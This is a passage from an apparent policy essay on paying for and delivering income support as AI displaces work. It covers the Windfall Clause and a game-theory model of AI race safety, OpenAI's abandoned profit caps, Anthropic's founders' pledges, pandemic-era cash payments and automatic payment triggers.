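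The Fifth Amendment creates a second risk, because it forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. Courts have generally held that a tax is not a taking. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop, which in one year was 47%. Shareholders could argue that requiring them to hand over half of a company is much more like the raisin requirement than a tax.

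Existing owners would lose half the value of their stakes, even though, as supporters fairly point out, companies would create new shares and nobody would lose the ones they hold. Letting companies pay in cash would make the charge look more like a normal tax, but OpenAI would then owe about $700 billion, seventy times its latest quarterly revenue.

The Court's ruling would be hard to predict because it appears never to have considered a federal tax that companies could pay only in their own new shares. Congress passed the tax at issue in *Moore* in December 2017, and the Court upheld it in June 2024. If a challenge to the share tax took as long and judges froze the transfer of shares in the meantime, the first payment could come more than six years after the law passed.

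### The state as owner and regulator

DeHaven objects that a government with shares in AI companies could not treat them neutrally, since it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. This conflict of interest could weaken regulation. Officials who delayed the release of a dangerous model would cut the dividend that pays for voters' cheques. A regulator could favour companies the public owned shares in over new rivals still below the $200 million threshold.

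Norway largely avoids this problem because its fund invests only abroad and owns at most 10% of any listed company, so the Norwegian state rarely regulates a business it partly controls. A 5% American stake without voting rights would carry less risk of political control than Sanders's 50%, but a company that gave the government shares might still expect lighter rules in return. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the same concern about OpenAI's offer.

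Sanders argues that the public should control AI companies because their unelected leaders already make decisions that affect everyone. His bill would separate the commission from the agencies that regulate AI, require it to publish its votes every quarter, and bar it from using its shares to coordinate rival companies. The bill would also bar the fund from bailing out a failing AI company.

Those protections depend on the commission staying independent of the White House. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing such limits on dismissal since 2020. If a president could replace commissioners at will, one person would gain great influence over half the votes in every large AI company in the country. Giving shares directly to citizens, as the children's accounts do, would avoid that concentration,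 though scattered small shareholders would have little practical say over the companies.

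## The Windfall Clause and other company promises

AI companies could also promise to share their gains before any government requires it. The most detailed proposal is the Windfall Clause, a contract to give away part of any enormous profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed it at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). No AI company appears to have signed such a contract. OpenAI's limits on its investors' profits came closest, but the company dropped them in 2025.

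### What a company would owe

A company's obligation would depend on its yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (GDP for the whole world). O'Keefe and colleagues count profits of at least 1% of gross world product as a windfall. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets.

| Profits as a share of world product | Share of profits in that band to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
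| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits of 2% of world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the last 1%:

0 + (0.01 × 0.9%) + (0.20 × 1%) = 0.209% of world product

A company with profits equal to 2% of world product would give away about 10.5% of them. World product is now roughly $120 trillion, so the company would earn $2.4 trillion a year and give away about $251 billion. That would be about $30 a year for each person alive. If the money went only to American adults, each would get about $930 a year, less than one month of a $1,000-a-month UBI.

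| Yearly profit | Share of world product | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $261 billion (Nvidia's latest rate, after tax) | 0.2% | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18% |

When O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause, only Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, would have owed anything. Nvidia would now owe a little too, but its profits would have to grow more than fourfold to reach the 20% band.

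The amount companies owe under the clause depends on how concentrated profits are, not on how many people have lost their jobs. If one company earned profits equal to 9% of world product, it would owe about $1.9 trillion a year. If ten companies each earned 0.9%, they would owe less than $100 billion a year in total. So if several companies shared the market, AI could replace most workers without the clause raising much money.

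### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of recipients open but sketch three possible arrangements. In the first, a panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics would give grants to the projects that improved welfare most per dollar. The second is a fund that would use AI to work on the United Nations' development goals. Only the third, a Windfall Trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, resembles a UBI.

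They doubt that all the money should be given as cash, because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, appear to do more good per dollar. They also prefer worldwide to national giving. Both preferences are reasonable for a charity, but they mean that a laid-off office worker in Ohio might receive $30 a year or nothing. Setting up a panel to choose grants would also take time, and a trust for everyone would have to find and pay eight billion people.

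In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity for misusing its money. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest giving an outside party the right to sue the recipients' managers, to keep them honest.

### Why a company might sign

Companies already give to charity for selfish reasons, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect the same motives to apply to the Windfall Clause. A company that signed could gain customers' goodwill and recruit more easily. One study they cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. Governments might also be slower to tax or seize a company that had promised to share its profits with their citizens.

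These benefits would start at once, while the cost would come much later, if ever. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounting payments by 10% a year, they put the cost of that promise at about $650 million today. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug maker Gilead, gave about $450 million.

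The promise would now cost more to make. If a company has a 10% chance of owing $251 billion a year from 2032, the same method puts the cost today at about $133 billion, nearly a tenth of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion valuation. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this problem and called the project time-sensitive, because a company that expected a windfall would be less likely to sign. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said he had pitched the idea informally to a few places and that most had reacted well. He later worked at OpenAI, which had helped to fund the report, but OpenAI did not adopt the clause either.

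### Whether US law allows it

Company directors must act in the interests of the corporation, so shareholders might sue to stop them from giving away billions. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions. But gifts must be reasonable, and courts have looked to the federal tax code, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income. The company in the 2% example would be just over that limit, and a more profitable one would be well over it.

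O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, but that did not make the grant unreasonable. O'Keefe said that courts had sided with the company in all seven shareholder challenges to corporate giving.

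Shareholders would also normally have only three years from the signing to sue. After that, a court would be reluctant to cancel payments that recipients had a contractual right to receive.

The argument relies on windfalls being unlikely, so it is good for a company that signed in 2020 but weaker for one that signs now. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. Their boards would therefore have more freedom to sign than an ordinary company's.

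### How the promise could fail

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might bribe or threaten officials, or win every lawsuit. They suggest signing the clause under the law of a country with strong courts, making the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving the recipients shares in the company. Recipients could also have a right to use any AI that would help the company in court. O'Keefe said the general problem of keeping such companies under the law was unsolved.

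Some ways of evading the clause are easier to block. A company could book its profits in a subsidiary, but the contract can count the whole group's profits, wherever they are earned. Or it could sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so its shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid.

Spending is harder to police because a company that puts all its income into chips and research, as AI companies now do, reports little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the payment on market value instead, but a company might then owe money it did not have.

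Competitors that refuse to sign are another problem, because investors would rather put money into a company that keeps all its profits. The suggested remedy is for the signatory to pay recipients in shares that rank behind those of new investors. This protects the company's ability to raise money, but the recipients would be paid last.

### A model of companies racing to build AI

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used game theory to study when companies would want to sign such a clause. They started from an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which companies race to build transformative AI and each chooses how careful to be. Care slows a company down, so the winner is the company with the highest score, which is its capability minus its level of safety. The winner's level of safety is also the probability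 of avoiding a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

How careful the leader is depends on its lead and on "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 for how bad it would be to lose to a rival, where 1 means as bad as a disaster. When every company knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety is:

safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Suppose every company has promised to give away half the prize if it wins, and regards that donation as a fifth as bad as a disaster. Losing the race then matters less, because half the prize goes to good causes whoever wins. Enmity falls to about 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. The winner gives up half the prize but is much more likely to avoid a disaster, so on balance it gains.

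In Bova and colleagues' standard case, there are two companies, enmity is 0.5, and capability varies between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the average risk of disaster is about 23%. If both companies pledge the whole prize before they know who is ahead, the risk falls to zero. Each company is better off signing if it thinks the donations are no more than about 0.4 times as bad as a disaster. Signing is worthwhile in more cases when there are more companies, when their capabilities are closer, or when enmity is higher, because the race is then more dangerous. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one bound.

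They also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, although the leader would want a weaker clause. The losers would certainly want to keep it. But the leader, the only company that would have to pay, has much more reason to withdraw than that conclusion suggests. In the standard case, the leader is far enough ahead in 56% of races to be completely safe without a clause, and then a pledge only costs it money. If both companies had pledged everything and considered the donations a fifth as bad as a disaster, the leader would prefer no clause in 64% of races.

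Bova and colleagues assume that the winner pays what it pledged. Their strongest results also require a pledge of the whole prize, but the company in the 2% example would give about a tenth. With a lead of 0.2 and the same view of donations, pledging a tenth raises safety only from 0.4 to about 0.44.

### The case for sharing ownership earlier

The Collective Intelligence Project argues that governments would act long before a company earned 1% of world GDP. AT&T's Bell System had revenue of less than 0.4% of world GDP at its peak in the 1970s, and the US government broke it up. Britain nationalised the East India Company. If governments broke up or nationalised an AI company, the Windfall Clause would never apply. If they could not, a contract would probably not bind the company either.

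Its criticism of the amounts rests partly on a mistake. It states that a company with profits equal to 10% of world GDP would donate about 1.81% of those profits. The donation would actually be 1.81% of world GDP, or 18% of the profits.

Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, so people who live on payments from an AI economy would have little leverage if those payments were cut. Their model for acting before then is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, housing and business loans. A modern version might require a trucking company to hand over shares, some of them to its drivers, in return for permission to run driverless trucks.

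O'Keefe and colleagues had already answered part of this. They present the clause as an addition to taxes and public ownership, and would let a well-designed global tax replace it. They also argue that companies resist giving up shares now because the cost is immediate, but would more readily promise to pay in an unlikely future. Small payments in the 0.1% to 1% band would get a company used to paying and give the recipients evidence in court that the company meant its promise to be binding.

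The critics are right about enforcement, and the race model supports them because the winner often has reason to leave the agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues are also right that it is harder to get companies to accept early sharing. But no court has to enforce a transfer of shares that has already happened, and a company may be willing to make one when it wants public goodwill, as Anthropic did before its shares went on sale in 2026.

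### OpenAI's profit caps

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors but limited how much each of them could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. The nonprofit, which controlled the company, would have received all the money above the caps, not 20% or 50% of it, so in one respect this plan went much further than the Windfall Clause.

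OpenAI loosened this promise, then abandoned it. In 2023 The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped company with OpenAI Group PBC, which has ordinary shares and no caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% and rights to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over a long period. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the foundation kept control of the company.

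Critics thought OpenAI had broken a promise, because it had told the public that profits above a fixed cap would belong to humanity, then removed the cap when such profits began to look possible. Former employees and prominent academics had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop an earlier version of the restructuring plan, which would also have ended the nonprofit's control.

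The case for the change is that the nonprofit traded a claim it might never have collected for one with a market value. Under the caps, investors were paid first, and the nonprofit might have waited decades for anything. Sam Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when many were competing. Investors had also made part of their funding depend on the restructuring, and without that money there might have been much less to share.

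Which arrangement is better for the public depends on how much OpenAI earns. OpenAI has not published the total of the caps, but suppose investors and employees could have received up to $2 trillion. If the company paid out $1 trillion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the caps and would get $260 billion with a 26% stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have got $8 trillion under the caps and would get $2.6 trillion with the stake, plus whatever the extra share rights were worth. The caps become better once payouts pass about 1.35 times the total cap. So the new arrangement is better if AI is an ordinary success, and much worse if AI does most of the world's work and OpenAI earns a large part of the income.

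The people who were supposed to benefit could not enforce the old arrangement. The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead after negotiating conditions. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now owns a rival AI company, sued for $150 billion and a return to the nonprofit structure, but the jury found he had sued too late, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues had expected time limits to protect a Windfall Clause from shareholders, but in this case a time limit protected a company that had changed its promise.

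OpenAI and Microsoft dropped another promise that depended on future AI. They had agreed that Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's newer technology once OpenAI built AGI (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

The foundation's stake and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of that value. The restructuring was only two months old when the year ended, and the foundation has since hired more staff and promised to do much more. Its priorities include disease research and reducing the harm AI does, not cash payments. Even if it sold 5% of its holdings every year and gave all the proceeds to American adults, they would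 each receive about $31 a year.

### Founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the price of its November 2026 share offering. The pledges are not legally binding. The company's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026).

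The value of the pledges also changes with the share price. In October, at the last private valuation, they were worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). They gained more than $30 billion in a month and could lose as much just as quickly.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a firmer commitment. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Commits 5% of its Stock to a New 'Public Benefit' Fund* (2026) reported the plan in October. By its offering, the company had put 846.8 million shares into the fund, worth about $74 billion soon after trading began. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts by up to three to one.

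Earlier pledges had a mixed record. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, promise to give away more than half their wealth, but the pledge is not binding. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that only one living couple among the original American signatories had given away that much. Entrepreneurs who take the Founders Pledge promise less, but they are bound to give a share of what they make when they sell their companies. Google promised about 1% of its equity and profits to charity when it went public in 2004, and followed through the next year.

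Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most measurable good with each donation and favours causes such as global health and AI safety, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Those causes may well be the best use of the money, but people in rich countries who lose their wages would be unlikely to receive much of it. Even if the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and its fund sold everything at the values given here and gave all the proceeds to American adults, each adult would receive a single payment of about $1,300.

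## Paying people quickly in an emergency

Governments can sometimes pay people quickly, whereas a company that signed a Windfall Clause might owe nothing for decades. After closing workplaces in the spring of 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19, several governments got cash to millions of people within about a month of proposing the payments.

| Scheme | Proposal to law | Law to first payment | Reach | Cost | Who missed out |
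|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stimulus payments, first round | 10 days | 14 days | 168 million payments | $280 billion | Millions who do not file tax returns |
| Brazil's Auxílio Emergencial | 15 days | 7 days | 68 million people | R$293 billion | People who struggle to use apps and public services |
| Togo's Novissi | Ministers acted under emergency powers | About 10 days from the start of work | 820,000 people by March 2021 | $24 million | People without a phone or a voter card |
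| Britain's furlough scheme | 5 days | About a month | 11.7 million jobs | £70 billion | Many freelancers and people who had just changed jobs |

On 17 March 2020, Steven Mnuchin, then the US Treasury secretary, proposed sending people cheques. President Trump signed the payments into law in the CARES Act ten days later, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began paying on 10 April. Adults got up to $1,200 and children $500, with less for people on high incomes. By 3 June the IRS had paid all 159 million people whose details it held, according to Holtzblatt and Karpman (2020), writing for the Tax Policy Center.

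Later rounds were faster because the IRS could reuse its lists and software. The Government Accountability Office's *Stimulus Checks* shows that payments began two days after the law was enacted in the second round and six days after in the third. The three rounds cost $837.5 billion and gave each eligible adult up to $3,200, a little over three months of a $1,000-a-month UBI.

Britain's scheme replaced far more of a lost wage. The government paid 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. Ministers announced it on 20 March 2020, employers could claim from 20 April, and the money reached them about a week later. But the scheme relied on employers to pass on the money and was meant to keep jobs open until workers could return, so it would be little use to someone who had permanently lost their job to AI.

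On 18 March, Brazil's economy minister proposed payments of R$200 a month, and Congress raised the amount to R$600 (about $115 at the time). J1 Diário reported a plan for three payments to 54 million people, costing R$98 billion. The government extended the scheme as the pandemic continued, and it eventually cost three times that amount.

### Lists, accounts and borrowing

All four governments started from lists they already had. The IRS had tax returns and the bank details people supply for refunds, and Britain's tax office had the reports employers send each time they run payroll. Brazil had a register of poor families, but many informal workers were not on it. They applied through an app or website, a state data company checked their claims against other government records, and the state bank Caixa opened digital accounts for those who needed them. On 17 April, eight days after the first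 payments, Caixa began paying 9.1 million people from outside the welfare registers, as A Gazeta do Acre (2020) reported.

*Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti 2021) describes how a small team built a payment system in ten days using Togo's voter register. The country had no register of poor households, and its last census was nine years old, but the voter register had been updated for an election in February 2020 and listed the occupations and home areas of 3.6 million of the country's 3.85 million adults. Applicants dialled a short code on any mobile phone and typed in their voter card number. If the register showed an informal job in an area under lockdown, the system credited the applicant's mobile money account, which works like a simple bank account run by a phone company.

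The system went live on 8 April and paid people the same day, according to *Small nation, clever COVID strategy*. It crashed that day under 3.9 million attempted registrations, but within a week nearly 450,000 people had their money. Webster, Boko and Akogbeto explain in *G2Px in Togo* that phone companies were able to open accounts automatically for recipients who had none because the regional central bank had relaxed its identity checks. By January 2021 the programme had created 170,278 accounts (World Bank, 2021).

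The payments were small. Men received about $19 a month and women about $23, and the average recipient got $29 in total over the first year.

A government that pays from an old list misses anyone who is not on it. Holtzblatt and Karpman cite estimates that 12 million eligible Americans were at risk of missing the first stimulus payment because they earned too little to have to file a tax return. The IRS also sent $1.4 billion to more than a million dead people, and failed to send 445,000 other recipients the extra money for children (Tax Notes' *Chief Counsel Advice Enabled Stimulus for the Dead, GAO Says* (2020)). In Britain, the National Audit Office found that as many as 2.9 million people did not qualify for the furlough scheme or the parallel scheme for the self-employed.

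Nearly a third of people in Togo had no mobile phone, and women were less likely than men to own one. When the government extended Novissi to poor rural areas, researchers trained software to estimate poverty from how people used their phones. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports that this method missed 53% of the poorest people it was meant to reach, while the government's other options would have missed 59% to 78%. Its precision fell by 10% to 14% when the data or the model was about 18 months old. A payment list built for one emergency may therefore be a poor guide to who needs help in the next.

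Errors were rarer when a scheme had simple rules. GAO put wrong payments at about 2% in the first American round, when officials checked little beyond identity and income on a tax return. Brazil's rules depended on informal earnings and on who lived with whom, which officials could not verify. Brazil's federal audit court (TCU) estimated in its *Balanço da Fiscalização do Auxílio Emergencial* (2022) that R$54 billion, or 18% of the total, went to ineligible people. Those it identified included more than 700,000 civil servants and members of the armed forces. A UBI would avoid most of these errors because it has no income test, but it would still need an accurate list of living residents.

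None of the four governments waited for new revenue. The US federal deficit rose from about $1 trillion in fiscal 2019 to $3.1 trillion in fiscal 2020, at a time when the government could borrow for ten years at less than 1% interest. Borrowing is a reasonable way to cover a temporary emergency, but if AI replaced most paid work, the need would be permanent. A $12,000 UBI paid for by borrowing would add more to the debt every year than the government borrowed in all of fiscal 2020.

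Legislators also largely agreed in March 2020, and the Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 votes to 0 two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. Governments had ordered people to stop working, so the case for compensating them was obvious, as it was for drafted soldiers in Scheve and Stasavage's history of taxing the rich. Job losses from AI would probably build up over months or years, and people would disagree about the cause.

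### Delay and fraud in unemployment benefits

American unemployment insurance was the natural way to help people who had lost their jobs, but it performed much worse than the cheques. Each state runs its own system, some of them on software from the 1970s and 1980s. New claims jumped from under 300,000 a week to more than 6 million. New Jersey's governor publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

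Congress wanted to replace workers' lost wages, but many state computers could not calculate a different supplement for each person. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, so most recipients got more than they had earned at work. It also created a programme for self-employed and gig workers, whom ordinary unemployment insurance excludes. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took 38 days on average to make the first payment under that programme, and many people waited much longer.

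The new programme initially let applicants report their past earnings without proof, and criminals used stolen identities to claim benefits in several states at once. Federal auditors estimated in 2023 that fraud amounted to between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

These systems would matter again if AI caused large job losses. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for repairing unemployment insurance before inventing a new programme for AI. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that applicants must have earned enough over roughly the past year and be looking for work, so a graduate who never found a first job would get nothing. Delayed payments would quickly hurt many families, since 37% of Americans said in a 2025 Federal Reserve survey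 that they could not cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent.

### Six months of child payments

The United States came closest to a basic income in 2021, when it made monthly payments to families with children. Parents could already claim a tax credit of up to $2,000 a year per child, but the poorest families received only part of it or nothing, because the amount depended on their earnings. The American Rescue Plan, which President Biden signed on 11 March 2021, raised the credit to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six, and gave the full amount to families with no earnings. The law required the IRS to pay half of it in advance, in monthly instalments.

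The first monthly child payments, of $250 or $300 per child, went out on 15 July, 126 days after the law was signed. They took much longer than the cheques because the IRS had never run a monthly programme and had to build one. According to GAO, the payments covered about 84% of American children and cost $93.5 billion, less than the lowest official estimate of unemployment fraud.

The law covered only one year. Democrats had passed it without a single Republican vote, and they needed all 50 of their senators to extend it. The House passed an extension in November 2021 as part of a larger spending bill. On 19 December Senator Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat who objected to the cost and wanted a work requirement for parents, said he would not vote for the bill. The monthly payments ended after the sixth, which went out on 15 December.

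| Year | Children in poverty | What was in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.6% | Ordinary tax credit |
| 2020 | 9.7% | Stimulus payments and extra unemployment benefits |
| 2021 | 5.2% | The same, plus the larger child credit |
| 2022 | 12.4% | Ordinary tax credit |

These Census Bureau figures use the supplemental poverty measure, which counts taxes and benefits. The child credit caused only part of the change, because stimulus payments also ended and prices rose in 2022. Bureau researchers estimated that the 2021 rate would have been about 8.1% without the larger credit, so the expansion alone kept roughly 2 million children out of poverty.

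The IRS showed that it could pay most families with children every month, and the payments worked, but Congress let them stop. Alaska pays its dividend from an existing fund, while continuing the child payments required new borrowing or taxes and another vote within months, before families had much time to come to rely on them. In 2025 Congress raised the child tax credit to $2,200 but again left the poorest families without the full amount.

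### Trump's tariff dividend

On 9 November 2025, President Trump promised that everyone except people on high incomes would receive at least $2,000 from tariff revenue. The IRS still knew how to send such payments, but nobody had written a law to authorise them. Gore (2025) reported in *Experts Raise Doubts About Trump's Dividend Payment Proposal* that there was no final plan and that fiscal experts thought the tariffs raised too little to fund the payments. According to Fortune (2025), payments on the pandemic model could have cost $600 billion, against about $200 billion in tariff revenue. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, suggested that the dividend might just be tax cuts already on the president's agenda.

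In January 2026 Trump said he could send the money without Congress (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plans on Sending $2,000 Rebate Checks Without Congress* (2026)). A month later the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law he had relied on did not allow him to impose tariffs. About $175 billion was then subject to refund claims, according to Pringle (2026). Stephen Kates, an analyst at the financial website Bankrate, called the chance of a dividend "effectively zero" (CNBC's *Did tariff dividend checks just become more likely?*).

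ABC News' *Trump promised $2,000 tariff 'dividends,' but they still haven't materialized* (2026) reported that nobody had received anything ten months after the promise. By then Trump was promising $5,000 to every adult citizen if Republicans kept control of Congress, but they lost both houses in November. The payments would have cost about $1.22 trillion and also needed a law, according to Gioino's *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress* (2026).

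An earlier "DOGE dividend" ended the same way. It was supposed to return a fifth of the savings from Trump's cost-cutting department, but auditors found that the department could not verify 96% of the savings it claimed on grants (Gioino, 2026, in *Trump's first term had real stimulus checks*). An AI dividend that depends on expected profits would carry the same risk.

In 2020, a divided Congress took ten days to pass a law for emergency payments. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress throughout the year after Trump promised tariff-funded payments, but passed no law to make them.

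### How an automatic trigger works

Legislators can try to remove that uncertainty by passing a law before the emergency that triggers payments automatically. The law has to specify which statistic triggers the payments, at what threshold, what is paid and when payments stop. The United States has had such a law since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme gives more weeks of support to people who have used up their ordinary unemployment insurance.

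Two proposals applied the idea to AI in April 2026. OpenAI's policy paper called for "adaptive safety nets," and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, proposed an AI Dividend.

| | Extended Benefits | OpenAI's safety nets | Bores's AI Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | A state's unemployment rate, averaged over three months | Measures of job losses from AI | Labour force participation, wages in affected industries, productivity compared with job growth |
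| Threshold | 6.5%, and at least a tenth higher than in the same months of either of the last two years | "Defined thresholds", with no figures | "Sustained" or "rapid" changes, with no figures |
| Payment | 13 more weeks of benefits, or 20 weeks once the rate reaches 8% | Cash, training and wage insurance | Cash, in amounts not yet set |
| Off switch | The rate no longer meets the threshold, after at least 13 weeks | Labour market measures recover | None described |

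States can choose whether to use the version of Extended Benefits in the table, but all of them must use a stricter one based on the share of insured workers claiming benefits.

Suppose a state's unemployment rate starts at 4.5% and rises by a quarter of a point every month. The three-month average reaches 6.5% in the ninth month, and officials publish it in the tenth. The extra weeks of benefits can then begin without a vote, which would be well within two years of large job losses.

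A bigger problem is that Extended Benefits can end while unemployment is still high, so it suits a temporary recession but not a lasting loss of jobs. If unemployment jumped from 4.5% to 10% and stayed there, the state would meet the threshold for about two years. In the third year the rate would have to be 11% to count as a tenth higher than before, so the extra benefits would end with one worker in ten still unemployed. Congress addressed this problem after the 2008 financial crisis by temporarily letting states compare their rates with those of three years earlier. Even while the programme was active, a recipient in most states would run out of benefits after at most 46 weeks.

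OpenAI's plan might have a similar weakness. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* would first make unemployment insurance and other existing programmes work properly, then add support that expands when disruption crosses the thresholds. Quartz reported that the extra support would shrink automatically as the job market recovered. If the support depended on how many workers AI had replaced in the past year, payments would fall once AI had taken most of the jobs it could take. Tying payments to how many people have work would be safer.

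In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores describes his plan as insurance that depends on economic conditions, "not political discretion". A token tax and changes to business taxes would supply part of the money. The government would also take warrants in AI companies, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If it could buy at $300 and the shares rose to $500, it would gain $200 on each share, but it would gain nothing if they never passed $300. He wants the warrants to pay off in the same future in which people need the dividend but, like the shares in Sanders's fund, they would do so only if AI companies kept the gains from AI. ForkLog's *US Proposal for 'AI Dividends' to Citizens* notes that the plan does not specify how much people would receive or how often.

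### Choosing the statistic

Job statistics do not record why people lost their jobs. American programmes that help only people who lost work for a particular reason have been slow and narrow. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who had lost jobs to imports, required groups of workers to petition the Labor Department, whose investigators decided whether trade was to blame. The cause would be harder to establish with AI, because a company may stop hiring rather than lay people off. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to tick a box on layoff notices if automation was a reason. According to news reports in early 2026, none had done so.

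According to Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick would expand help for all unemployed workers, which avoids having to determine why each person lost their job. This costs more, but it is hardly a mistake, since people who lose jobs in an ordinary recession also need money.

Bores's measures could trigger payments for reasons other than AI. The share of American adults who work or look for work has fallen since 2000, largely because the population has aged. In 2002 and 2003, long before modern AI, productivity rose quickly while the number of jobs fell. In July 2024 unemployment crossed a threshold that the economist Claudia Sahm had designed to start automatic cash payments early in a recession, but no recession followed. Payments after a false alarm like that would have cost well under 1% of GDP. A full UBI would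 cost about a tenth of GDP, so legislators would probably set the threshold for starting it much higher and accept a longer wait.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls high unemployment the strongest single signal, but recommends also tracking labour force participation, wages and labour's share of income, since people might keep their jobs but earn less. It proposes increasing help as unemployment rises. At 5%, the measures would include training grants and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. Because help wouldn't depend on a single all-or-nothing threshold, an error in the unemployment figure would do less damage.

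If a statistic triggers payments, whoever controls the statistic has some control over the payments. In August 2025, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job figures. That autumn, a government shutdown stopped the bureau from collecting its household survey, so it never published an unemployment rate for October. A law could guard against political interference and missing data by using several sources, including the benefit claims that states count every week, and by specifying what happens when a figure is missing.

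Legislators can also override a trigger, as Alaska's have done with their dividend formula. In the summer of 2021, about half of the states stopped paying federal pandemic unemployment benefits months before they were due to end, because their governors thought the money was keeping people from taking jobs. A fixed end date in a law can do as much harm. Congress set the $600 weekly supplement to expire at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%, and did not agree on a $300 replacement until late December.

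Ioana Marinescu, who studied Alaska's dividend with Damon Jones, suggests combining two schemes in *Resilient by Design*. Workers displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, and everyone would get a small cash payment funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. Making regular payments would keep the list of recipients and their bank details up to date, and would give voters a program to defend before an emergency began. Even $50 a month for every American adult would cost about $162 billion a year, roughly fifteen times what a 10% token tax would now raise from OpenAI and Anthropic.

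## How long permanent welfare programmes took

Unlike the emergency payments of 2020, a UBI that replaced lost wages would have to last for decades, so state pensions and public health insurance are closer precedents. The table lists seven such programmes and two guaranteed-income schemes that failed.

| Programme | First serious proposal | Law | First payment or service | Reach at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
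| German health insurance | 1881 | June 1883 | December 1884 | About 9% of the population by the end of 1885 |
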